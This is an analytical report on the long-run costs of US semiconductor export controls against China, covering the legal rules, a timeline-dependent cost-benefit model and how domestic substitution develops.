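# The long-run costs of chip export controls: domestic substitution, rerouted supply chains and separate technology systems

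## What the controls cover and what counts as a lasting cost

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. Since 2018 the United States has used such rules to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from China. A control can work for years and still leave the country that imposed it worse off later, because the denied country has a reason to build its own industry and a market for what that industry makes. The central dispute about the policy is whether that later loss outweighs the earlier gain.

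According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the policy has two stated aims: to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, and to preserve the American lead in chips and AI. Long-run costs put the second aim at risk.

### The layers of the technology stack

AI systems rely on a technology stack, a set of interdependent layers that runs from chipmaking tools through chips and software to AI models. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or in countries allied or friendly to it, dominate most of these layers. The controls depend on that concentration for their effect.

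| Layer | What it supplies | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Machines that print, etch and coat silicon | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Design software | Programs for laying out and checking a chip's circuits | Synopsys and Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned) |
| Fabs | Factories that make chips | TSMC (Taiwan), well ahead of Samsung and Intel at the leading edge |
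| Memory | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
| AI accelerators | Chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models | Nvidia (US), with AMD and Google behind; Huawei inside China |
| Programming software | Tools and libraries that let programmers use an accelerator | Nvidia's CUDA |
| Models | The trained systems that people use | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (US); Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete, often with freely downloadable models |

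Chipmakers group their manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes, which are labelled with a length, such as 16, 7, 5 or 3 nanometres. The label once matched a measurable feature on the chip, but it is now closer to a brand name, and one company's 7-nanometre process may differ from another's. A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and more computation per watt.

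The size of the features a fab can print depends mainly on lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print finer features in a single pass. A fab without EUV can still print small features by multi-patterning, which splits one layer of the circuit across several DUV exposures, so DUV matters to the controls almost as much as EUV does. Multi-patterning raises the cost per chip and tends to reduce the share of chips that work, because each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before.

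High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. An accelerator can multiply numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so without HBM much of its computing capacity would go unused. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint for Chinese production of AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series.

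### The legal instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export control rules. It can restrict exports by buyer, product type, destination or use, and the present system combines all four.

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled items without a licence. A listed company can get around it by moving work into a unit that the list does not name. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and Honor could resume buying and licensing foreign technology because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not list it. A rule of September 2025 would have extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, but Washington suspended it within weeks. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*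 (2026) prolongs that suspension to 10 January 2027.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. A fab in Taiwan that etches its wafers on American machines needs a US licence to sell the resulting chips to a restricted Chinese customer, even if no American company takes part in the sale. Since almost every advanced fab uses some American equipment, the rule reaches nearly the whole industry. It also gives foreign manufacturers a reason for design-out, which means removing a country's parts from a product so that that country's export rules no longer apply.

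For product-based controls, the Bureau measures how powerful a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. A companion measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that a designer cannot escape the rule simply by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

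### From Huawei's listing to the rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019. Foreign fabs could still make chips that Huawei designed until 2020, when the department extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei.

Two rules issued on 7 October 2022 extended export controls from individual companies to China as a whole. They covered equipment for making advanced chips and accelerators above a performance threshold, which was based on arithmetic speed and the speed of the connection to other chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia avoided the accelerator control by cutting the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800 and H800, its chips for China.

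A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection test with one based on performance density. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023, alongside a companion rule on chipmaking equipment. To stop resale to China through third countries, the two rules extended licence requirements to groups totalling 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

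In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted the inputs to Chinese production. It widened the foreign direct product rule to cover more chipmaking equipment and put HBM exports to all of China under control. The Bureau also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. But Changxin Memory Technologies, a leader of China's effort to make its own HBM, was still not on the list in September 2025 and could keep buying American tools.

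Policy on individual chips then reversed more than once. In 2025 the US government first required a licence for Nvidia's H20 and later approved its sale in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that licences for the more powerful H200 would be denied with case-by-case review.

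All these rules governed the movement of hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent time on a controlled chip in someone else's data centre, known as remote access. The Bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), partly to serve this demand.

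The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre provides a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance). That is just under 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate of about 750.

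Capacity in linked data centres counts together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading work over several sites. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that changes its customers after its chips are delivered, and passes the threshold as a result, needs authorisation from that point. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, is exempt.

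The same rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers chips more likely than in most countries to be diverted elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the Bureau receives the required monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, but the rule's own summary names only the five countries.

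The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That regulation would have put countries into three tiers, with free access for 18 close partners, caps on computing power for most other countries and presumed denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains in force after the repeal.

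Lawyers dispute one part of the November text. The Bureau maintains that its 2023 wording, which barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, already covered data centres that rented most of their capacity to such a company. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable, and WilmerHale note that the Bureau had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it lacked this authority. The House has passed that bill, but the Senate has not. Until the Senate passes it, the new control is open to legal challenge in a way that the older controls on hardware are not.

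By early December 2026 the rule was unchanged since publication and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, but chip sellers were already going further than it required. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing CNBC, reports that sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to drop Chinese customers altogether if they wanted further supplies. The rule allows such customers below the threshold. Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200s for which it holds licences, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

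Congress may tighten the controls again. Eastland reported that legislative leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, lawmakers would review changes to the export rules more closely under the AI Overwatch Act. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors are, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.

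### Transition costs and persistent costs

A loss counts as a cost of the controls only if it would not have happened anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. In 2014, four years before Washington began to tighten its rules, China adopted a national policy that aimed to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Some of the growth of Chinese suppliers since then would have happened without the controls, but some observers argue that the controls gave the effort new urgency. The Congressional Research Service records both positions without choosing between them.

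A transition cost is a loss that ends when trade adjusts, even if the control stays in force. For example, Singh reports that within days of the November rule, sellers appeared to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. If they find buyers at a similar price, the loss is a few weeks of delay and some legal fees. Nvidia's work on the A800 and H800 was also a transition cost. Compliance fits the definition less neatly because record-keeping continues for as long as the rule does, but it ends when the rule is lifted and does not compound.

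A persistent cost remains or grows after trade has adjusted. It can continue after the control ends because it comes from something people have built in the meantime, such as a factory, a trained workforce or a body of code. Suppose a control costs the imposing country $10 billion in its first year, $5 billion in its second and nothing afterwards, while a separate, persistent loss starts at $2 billion and grows by a fifth each year. The running total of the persistent loss passes $15 billion, the full amount of the first loss, in the sixth year. The importance of a loss in year six depends on the AI timeline, which is the expected number of years until AI systems are powerful enough to change economic or military power.

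Three costs can persist in this way:

- Domestic substitution is the replacement of a foreign supplier's product with one designed or made at home. Customers who cannot buy the better foreign product buy the local one, and their money and complaints help the local supplier improve it. The imposing country loses the sales. It also loses leverage, because a threat to cut off supply means little to a buyer who no longer needs it.
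- Rerouted supply chains are the paths that goods, production and computing power take around a control. Some of this rerouting is easily undone. Design-out is much less so: a manufacturer that has paid to replace and test an American component has little reason to pay again to restore it.
- A parallel stack is a second set of layers, from tools to models, that works without the first. Moving to it carries a switching cost, the one-time expense of changing from one supplier or platform to another, and that expense at first protects the incumbent. So does the network effect, the gain each user of a platform gets from other people using it. Once enough programmers have moved, both forces begin to protect the newcomer.

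It can be unclear from a single company's accounts whether a cost is temporary or lasting. Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres is near zero, according to an August company statement cited by The Standard. Nvidia loses little from this as long as buyers elsewhere take every chip it can make. But if its former Chinese customers rewrite their software for Huawei's processors in the meantime, many of them may not return when Nvidia can get export licences again.

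## Why the expected date of powerful AI changes the value of a control

The loss of Nvidia's Chinese customers could prove trivial or very expensive, depending on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in three years, the rise of a Chinese rival over the following decade may matter little. If it takes fifteen, the United States may have given up a large market for no lasting advantage. People who agree about the state of Chinese chipmaking can therefore disagree about export controls because they expect powerful AI at different times.

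### The argument from short timelines and the reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued for controls on the assumption that powerful AI was close. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have that many chips, he argued, but it was unclear whether China would. If China did, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might then take the lead by directing more talent, money and attention to military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time.

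Amodei's argument allows for some leakage. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models prompted the essay, reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Some had been bought legally and some had probably been smuggled. Amodei reasoned that traders can hide $1 billion of business, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. He also expected China's own accelerators to stay uncompetitive for some time. On this view, the controls only have to prevent very large purchases, and only until powerful AI arrives.

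Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took a more sceptical view on 27 January 2025, shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. He agreed that controls might help in the short term, since DeepSeek would have achieved even more with more computing power. In the long run he expected them to produce competitors in chips and chipmaking equipment, which the United States dominated. Thompson did not say how long that would take. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, says that if major advances in AI take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chipmaking capacity by then, and the controls may mainly have cost Nvidia revenue and hurried China towards self-sufficiency.

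Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis accepts both arguments and chooses between them according to when powerful AI is expected. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, from February 2025, he said that if the economy kept changing at the pace of the last 20 years, the controls would guarantee a Chinese victory in the long term. With growth of 2 or 3 per cent, he thought it foolish to cut off high technology and forgo the income. But he expected AI to change society massively in the short to medium term, and he put the dividing line somewhere between five and ten years. If the change came sooner than that, he thought computing power was the only thing the United States could usefully restrict, because China already has plenty of engineers and can build power stations and data centres faster than anyone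 else.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared with Patel, described how a control would do harm if AI took a long time to make a decisive difference. China is spending heavily on chip production, and its fabs could eventually have more capacity than the rest of the world and sell their chips everywhere, perhaps with subsidies. Meanwhile, Nvidia would have sold fewer chips and TSMC would have had fewer customers, so both would have had less money for the next generation of products. In this account, China's gains and the two companies' losses both take years to build up.

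The same disagreement over dates affects policy towards countries other than China. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment in late 2024, Sam Winter-Levy described three strategies for American AI exports, mainly with states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in mind. The first, control, keeps the most advanced technology within a small group of close allies. The second, diffusion, sells it widely and quickly so that foreign customers adopt American products before Chinese suppliers reach them. The third, leverage, grants access in return for concessions, such as security standards for data centres or limits on dealings with Huawei.

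Winter-Levy found that beliefs about timing often separate supporters of control from supporters of diffusion. Supporters of control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs, in which case even a brief delay to a rival may be worth large sacrifices. Supporters of diffusion more often compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through economies and armies. If they are right, the advantage will go to the countries that use AI most widely, and a lead of a year or two in the best models will matter much less. Leverage also depends on time, because access to chips can win fewer concessions once China can offer a substitute. However, beliefs about timing do not explain every position. Chipmakers wanted export markets long before the debate about powerful AI, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whom the controls hold back.

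### How quickly different controls take effect

Some critics argue that restricting chips fails no matter when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, the chips will come from fabs that are already running or under construction. If it arrives slowly, the buyers who can earn the most from chips will get them, and smuggling and rented computing power will undo much of the control.

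This argument has two weaknesses. It treats timelines as either short or long, but much of the disagreement is about the years between, roughly 2027 to 2035. In those years, a control imposed now could have taken effect and China might not yet have caught up. The argument also applies the slow pace of fab construction to sales of finished chips, which are much faster. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and took about five years to produce chips there, whereas a ban on selling accelerators reduces a buyer's supply as soon as its existing orders run out.

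A company needs roughly 6 to 12 months to buy and install a large batch of accelerators, then another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. A new control on chips therefore begins to affect a rival's AI systems after roughly one to two years, or sooner if the rival wanted the chips to run models it already had.

Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work than controls on chips because a fab keeps the machines it has and runs short only when it tries to expand or move to a finer process. A tool control imposed in 2025 might reduce chip output in the last years of the decade and affect AI systems from about 2030. Controls on HBM and chip design software probably take longer than chip controls but less time than tool controls. The one historical check on the tool estimate is China's loss of access to EUV machines in 2019. By 2023, the lack of them was visibly limiting SMIC,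 the country's largest contract chipmaker.

Because of these lags, the expected date of powerful AI affects which controls to choose as well as whether to have any. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, a new control on tools in late 2026 would come too late to matter much, though the tool controls of 2022 to 2024 would be reaching their full effect at about that time. If it arrives in 2033, controls on tools may matter more than controls on chips, because by then China's computing power will depend far more on what its own fabs can produce.

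In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in Stratechery in February 2025, Thompson recommended letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, letting Huawei manufacture at TSMC, and closing the loopholes in US controls on chipmaking tools. Chinese firms that could buy the best chips would have less reason to develop an alternative to Nvidia's software. Tighter tool controls would keep Chinese fabs behind, although Thompson conceded that they might also create Chinese toolmakers. Someone who expects powerful AI soon would find this combination hard to accept, because it gives up the control that works within two years and strengthens the one that takes about five years to work.

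Thompson's main reason for wanting to end the chip ban was Taiwan and had little to do with AI timelines. He argued that China has a strong incentive to leave the island alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips, and that the existing controls were weakening that incentive. In Stratechery's *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, he acknowledged that ending the ban might be a mistake and hoped that people who wanted tighter controls would admit they could be wrong too.

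### A model of benefits and costs

A small model makes the dispute easier to follow. Let *T* be the year in which powerful AI arrives, counted from the start of the control. The benefit, B(*T*), is the share of computing power that the control denies the rival in that year, compared with what the rival would have had without it. The cost is the sum of the losses in each year up to *T*. Let *f* be the fraction of those losses that the control caused, from 0 to 1. Then:

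net value = B(*T*) − *f* × [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(*T*)]

where c(1) is the cost in the first year, c(2) the cost in the second, and so on.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that powerful AI can arrive in year 3, 8 or 15. The control denies the rival 70 per cent of its computing power in year 3, 40 per cent in year 8 and none in year 15, because by then the rival makes enough good chips of its own. The yearly cost of the control starts at 2 and rises by 1 each year, so the total is 9 by year 3, 44 by year 8 and 135 by year 15. One percentage point of denied computing power is worth one unit of cost. The last two columns give the probabilities that two forecasters assign to each date.

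| Powerful AI arrives | Benefit | Total cost | Net value if *f* = 1 | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 70 | 9 | +61 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Year 8 | 40 | 44 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Year 15 | 0 | 135 | −135 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected net value | | | | +21.9 | −76.1 |

The two forecasters agree about the chips, the costs and the effect of the control in every year. They differ only in the probabilities they assign to when powerful AI will arrive, but that difference makes the control clearly worthwhile under one forecast and clearly harmful under the other.

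The gap narrows if *f*, the fraction of the losses that the control causes, is below 1. For the long-timeline forecaster, the expected benefit is 19 and the expected cost, with *f* = 1, is 95.1. The control therefore breaks even at *f* = 0.2, when four-fifths of the losses would have happened anyway. For the short-timeline forecaster, the control is worthwhile at any value of *f*, because the expected benefit of 54 exceeds the full expected cost of 32.1. Researchers disagree about the value of *f*, but China's adoption of a self-reliance policy in 2014 is a reason to think it is below 1.

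The smaller the share of the losses caused by the control (*f*), the less likely early arrival of powerful AI has to be for the control to break even. If the probability of arrival in year 8 stays at 30 per cent, a control that caused all of the losses breaks even when the probability of arrival in year 3 is about 49 per cent. The required probability falls to 31 per cent if the control caused half of the losses, and to 10 per cent if it caused a fifth. Someone who doubts that powerful AI is near can therefore still consistently support controls if they also believe China would have built most of its chip industry without them.

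Published forecasts cover a range that includes both forecasters in the table. In 2025 Amodei expected powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2029, and Lambert's guess for AI with the geopolitical weight of nuclear weapons was 2030 or a little later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, considers scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and leaves open how likely each is.

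### Does denied computing power measure the benefit?

The benefit side of the model assumes that less computing power means less useful AI. According to Lambert, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips, which a determined company can obtain under almost any control, while serving a product like ChatGPT to a large public might take 100,000. Patel gave a similar comparison for Meta, which had bought more than 400,000 accelerators and trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of them, or about 4 per cent. A control is therefore more likely to limit how much AI a country can run than to stop it from training a good model.

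That limit could still matter a great deal. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the computing power, it can run about ten times as many copies of an AI programmer or researcher. It can also run more experiments, which may lead to better models later. The control can serve this purpose even if some chips get through, but it has to keep the ratio large.

Better algorithms complicate the measure. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, because developers can redesign models and run them more efficiently. Amodei guessed that such improvements cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a country left with 30 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have had, as in year 3 of the example, would reach the same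 result about ten months late. With only a tenth of the chips, it would be about 20 months late.

This calculation suggests that a control gains months, but it assumes that the other side makes no progress. Amodei answered that American companies make or copy the same improvements and use the savings to build larger models, so the country with more chips stays ahead. This is a good answer as long as more computing power keeps producing more valuable AI. It is weaker if a certain level of ability is enough for most military and commercial purposes, because the country with fewer chips then reaches that level a little later and the difference stops mattering.

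Thompson and Amodei also disagree about whether the controls caused some of the improvements. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips, which made up for the chip's reduced connection speed. Thompson argued that this effort made sense only for a company that could not buy H100s. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. If Thompson is right, the denied share overstates the benefit, because the control also led the rival to use its chips more efficiently.

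The model also treats the arrival of powerful AI as a single event, but it may be gradual. Patel thought a system with the necessary abilities might exist in 2027 or 2028, but would at first cost too much to run for anyone to transform an economy with it. In that case, the relevant date is when a country has enough chips to use powerful AI widely. Gradual arrival makes the number of chips more important, but it also gives the rival more time to make its own.

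### What happens after powerful AI arrives?

The model excludes benefits and costs after year *T*. Amodei pointed out that AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead could become a durable one, though he presented this as a possibility. If it happens, the benefit of denying a rival computing power in year 3 continues long after the rival has caught up in chips. For the long-timeline forecaster with *f* = 1, the benefits would need to be about five times as large to justify the control.

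A lead is probably most likely to compound if powerful AI comes early. Forethought expects that an early jump in ability would come mainly from software, which can improve very fast, and that the developer would very likely be American. It sees a substantial possibility that China leads by 2035, especially if China makes its own chips, and puts the two countries about level by 2045. Forethought also expects progress after the automation of AI research to be slower in the later scenarios and to depend more on producing chips in volume, which may suit China. These forecasts are judgments, but they suggest that denying China a fixed share of computing power is less valuable the later powerful AI arrives. The invented benefits of 70, 40 and 0 may therefore understate how steeply the real benefit falls.

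The costs also continue past year *T*, because a Chinese chip industry does not disappear when powerful AI arrives. If the costs in the example run to year 15 in every case, they total 135, and the short-timeline forecaster's result changes from +21.9 to −81. Defenders of the model can reply that AI on the scale Amodei described would make the loss of some chip sales look insignificant. That may be true, but then the justification for the control is the great value of early AI, which the model should include explicitly.

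One way to be consistent is to extend both the benefits and the costs. Suppose the costs run to year 15, and the yearly benefit continues after arrival but shrinks by 10 each year until it is gone. Arrival in year 3 is then worth 280 in total, and arrival in year 8 is worth 100. The short-timeline forecaster's expected result is +63 and the long-timeline forecaster's is −77. The disagreement is almost unchanged, so it does not depend on where the counting stops, provided that benefits and costs are treated the same way.

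Thompson's concern about Taiwan suggests that a control could do great harm even if powerful AI arrives soon. He argued that China has had reason to wait, since its position relative to Taiwan improves each year. If the United States seemed about to develop AI of military importance while China was cut off from it, China might do better to act sooner. Suppose a war would do 1,000 units of harm on the scale used in the example. If the control made war about 6 percentage points more likely, that would cancel the entire net gain of 61 from arrival in year 3. Nobody can estimate that change with any confidence. The risk also grows as the control becomes more effective, so supporters cannot answer the concern by showing that the control works.

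### Changing the control as forecasts change

The model assumes that a government chooses a control once and keeps it until powerful AI arrives. A government could instead impose the control while early arrival seems likely and lift it if years pass without a breakthrough. ICLE recommends a similar approach: controls should be adaptable, and policymakers should state the forecasts behind them and set measures for judging whether those forecasts are proving right.

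In the example, suppose that powerful AI has not arrived by the end of year 5. The costs so far, 20, cannot be recovered, so the decision depends only on future costs and benefits. The short-timeline forecaster now gives a probability of 0.75 to arrival in year 8 and 0.25 to arrival in year 15. Keeping the control would gain 16 if AI arrives in year 8 (a benefit of 40 less three more years of costs) and lose 115 if it arrives in year 15. The expected loss is about 17, so this forecaster should now want to end the control, even though it was right to support it at the start.

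That conclusion holds only if the costs stop when the control is lifted. If half of each later year's cost would continue anyway, because Chinese customers have moved to Huawei and stay there, lifting the control saves only half as much. Keeping it then has an expected gain of about 7 over lifting it, so the short-timeline forecaster should leave it in place. The option to reverse a control is worth most when its costs are temporary, though temporary costs also matter least.

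Chatham House calls Washington's recent reversals and disagreements over chip exports the worst of both worlds. Companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot easily plan factories around rules that may change within a year. Chinese buyers face the same uncertainty. A company that is allowed to buy Nvidia chips again, but expects to lose that permission when policy next changes, has good reason to keep buying from Huawei as well.

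## How controls lead to domestic substitution, and how much they caused

A Chinese company that orders from Huawei as a precaution has already begun domestic substitution. Whether this shift produces a competitive Chinese industry depends on how much business moves to local suppliers and how fast they learn from it. How much of the shift the controls caused is a separate and harder question.

### How orders move to domestic suppliers

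Companies can start replacing American suppliers before export controls apply to them. In April 2018 the United States cut off sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The following year Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began to remove American products from its supply chain, although no significant US export control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and the company formed partnerships with several Chinese toolmakers. Gregory Allen recounts the case, which Nikkei Asia first reported, in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

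Japan's dispute with South Korea is a cleaner test of the effect of fear alone. In 2019 Japan announced controls on exports of strategic goods to South Korea but left enforcement to its officials, who in practice blocked nothing. The working paper *When Export Controls Backfire* finds that Korean imports from Japan still fell significantly, whether or not the announcement covered the goods, and that South Korea's productivity and exports rose. South Korea already had some of the world's best chipmakers, so it could probably respond more easily than China can at the leading edge.

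Suppliers add to domestic substitution by withdrawing from China further than the law requires. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that US controls broadly separated American and Chinese supply chains. American companies that had supplied a restricted Chinese customer also became less likely to take on other customers in China, probably because a new customer might resell to the restricted one.

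The orders then go to domestic firms, whose products are usually worse. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours a narrower policy, argues that Chinese suppliers gain both a stronger incentive to replace American ones and a larger market in which to do it. The market probably matters more than the incentive. An etching machine may perform well in a demonstration but drift out of adjustment after six weeks of continuous use, and its maker can learn this only from a fab that runs it every day. A fab that can buy foreign machines has little reason to help, because one ruined batch of wafers can cost more than the fab saves on a domestic machine. Controls give it a reason by blocking the foreign purchase.

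Government money speeds up domestic substitution. It can cover a local supplier's losses, build fabs that buy from that supplier, or come with a condition that a certain share of the equipment be Chinese. Such a condition moves orders to Chinese suppliers even when the foreign product is still on sale. Allen writes that after the ZTE case, Beijing told local governments to do everything in their power to promote the chip industry.

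But the threat of a control can also send orders abroad. Chinese fabs that expected tighter rules bought foreign tools early and stored them, and a fab can do this while paying a local supplier to develop replacements. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the revenue of the three largest American toolmakers grew faster in China than elsewhere. Allen suggests that this stockpiling may have reduced demand for Chinese tools for a time.

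### The learning curve

In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means the total number of units a company has ever made. If the cost is C₀ after x₀ units, then after x units it is:

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

The exponent *b* sets the speed of learning. Doubling output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32.

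Suppose that an entrant's unit cost is three times the incumbent's and falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of the entrant's cumulative output. The entrant reaches the incumbent's present cost after *n* doublings, where 0.8ⁿ = 1/3, so n = ln 3 / ln 1.25, or about 4.9. Its cumulative output must therefore grow to about 30 times its present level. This result is very sensitive to the rate of learning. If cost falls by 30 per cent per doubling, cumulative output must grow to about 8 times its present level, and if it falls by 10 per cent, to nearly 1,400 times.

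The incumbent also keeps producing and learning. If both companies learn at the same rate, each doubling of the incumbent's cumulative output requires one more doubling from the entrant:

required growth of the entrant's output = 3^(1/b) × growth of the incumbent's output

If the incumbent doubles its cumulative output in the meantime, the entrant needs about 60 times its present total. The table shows how many years that would take, using invented growth rates for cumulative output.

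| Entrant's cumulative output grows by | Years to equal cost if the incumbent stops learning | Years to equal cost if the incumbent's cumulative output grows by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 8 | 15 |
| 80% a year | 6 | 8 |

If a control sends the entrant orders that foreign suppliers can no longer fill, and this raises its growth from 50 to 80 per cent a year, the entrant reaches equal cost in year 8 instead of year 15. The control makes no visible difference in year 3, when the entrant is still far behind either way. In the previous section's example, powerful AI arrived in year 3, 8 or 15, so the faster growth would matter most if AI arrived in year 8.

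Until the entrant's cost falls to the incumbent's, someone has to pay the difference. If the incumbent's cost stays the same, the total comes to about 11 times what the incumbent would have spent to make the entrant's output so far. If a Chinese toolmaker has built machines that a foreign rival could have made for $1 billion, its customers or its government must cover about $11 billion in extra costs before it can compete on cost. When foreign machines are on sale, customers can buy those instead, so the state has to pay. Under a control, customers pay much of the difference themselves because they can't buy the cheaper product.

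The curve describes a company that makes the same kind of product more and more cheaply. It does not show that volume can overcome a missing technology. A fab that prints fine features with repeated DUV exposures can cut the cost of that method through practice, but practice will not give it an EUV machine. The curve also assumes that a company learns only from its own production, but a company can also hire a rival's engineers, buy foreign components, take advice from suppliers or steal designs. Chinese toolmakers have done all of these, and until October 2022 they could generally buy critical American components and consulting legally. The controls gave them more customers but cut them off from some of the suppliers and advisers they had learned from, so it is hard to know in advance whether the net effect would help or hurt them.

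### What China had planned before the controls

Allen's report makes the most detailed case that China would have tried to replace foreign tools even without export controls. In 2006 a national plan for science and technology called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and started large state projects to achieve it. In September 2015, before the action against ZTE, the government published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its programme for leadership in advanced manufacturing. Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for processes between 90 and 32 nanometres by 2020, and 30 per cent of it for processes between 20 and 14 nanometres by 2025. They were also to make immersion DUV machines, the advanced kind that prints through a film of water, by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030.

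China backed its plans with money through a state chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, which began in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. Naura, another large toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first country-wide controls. The fund's second round, in 2019, came to about 204 billion yuan and its third, in 2024, to 344 billion. The timing of these later rounds is consistent with alarm at the controls, but also with the normal growth of a programme that was moving on to more expensive factories.

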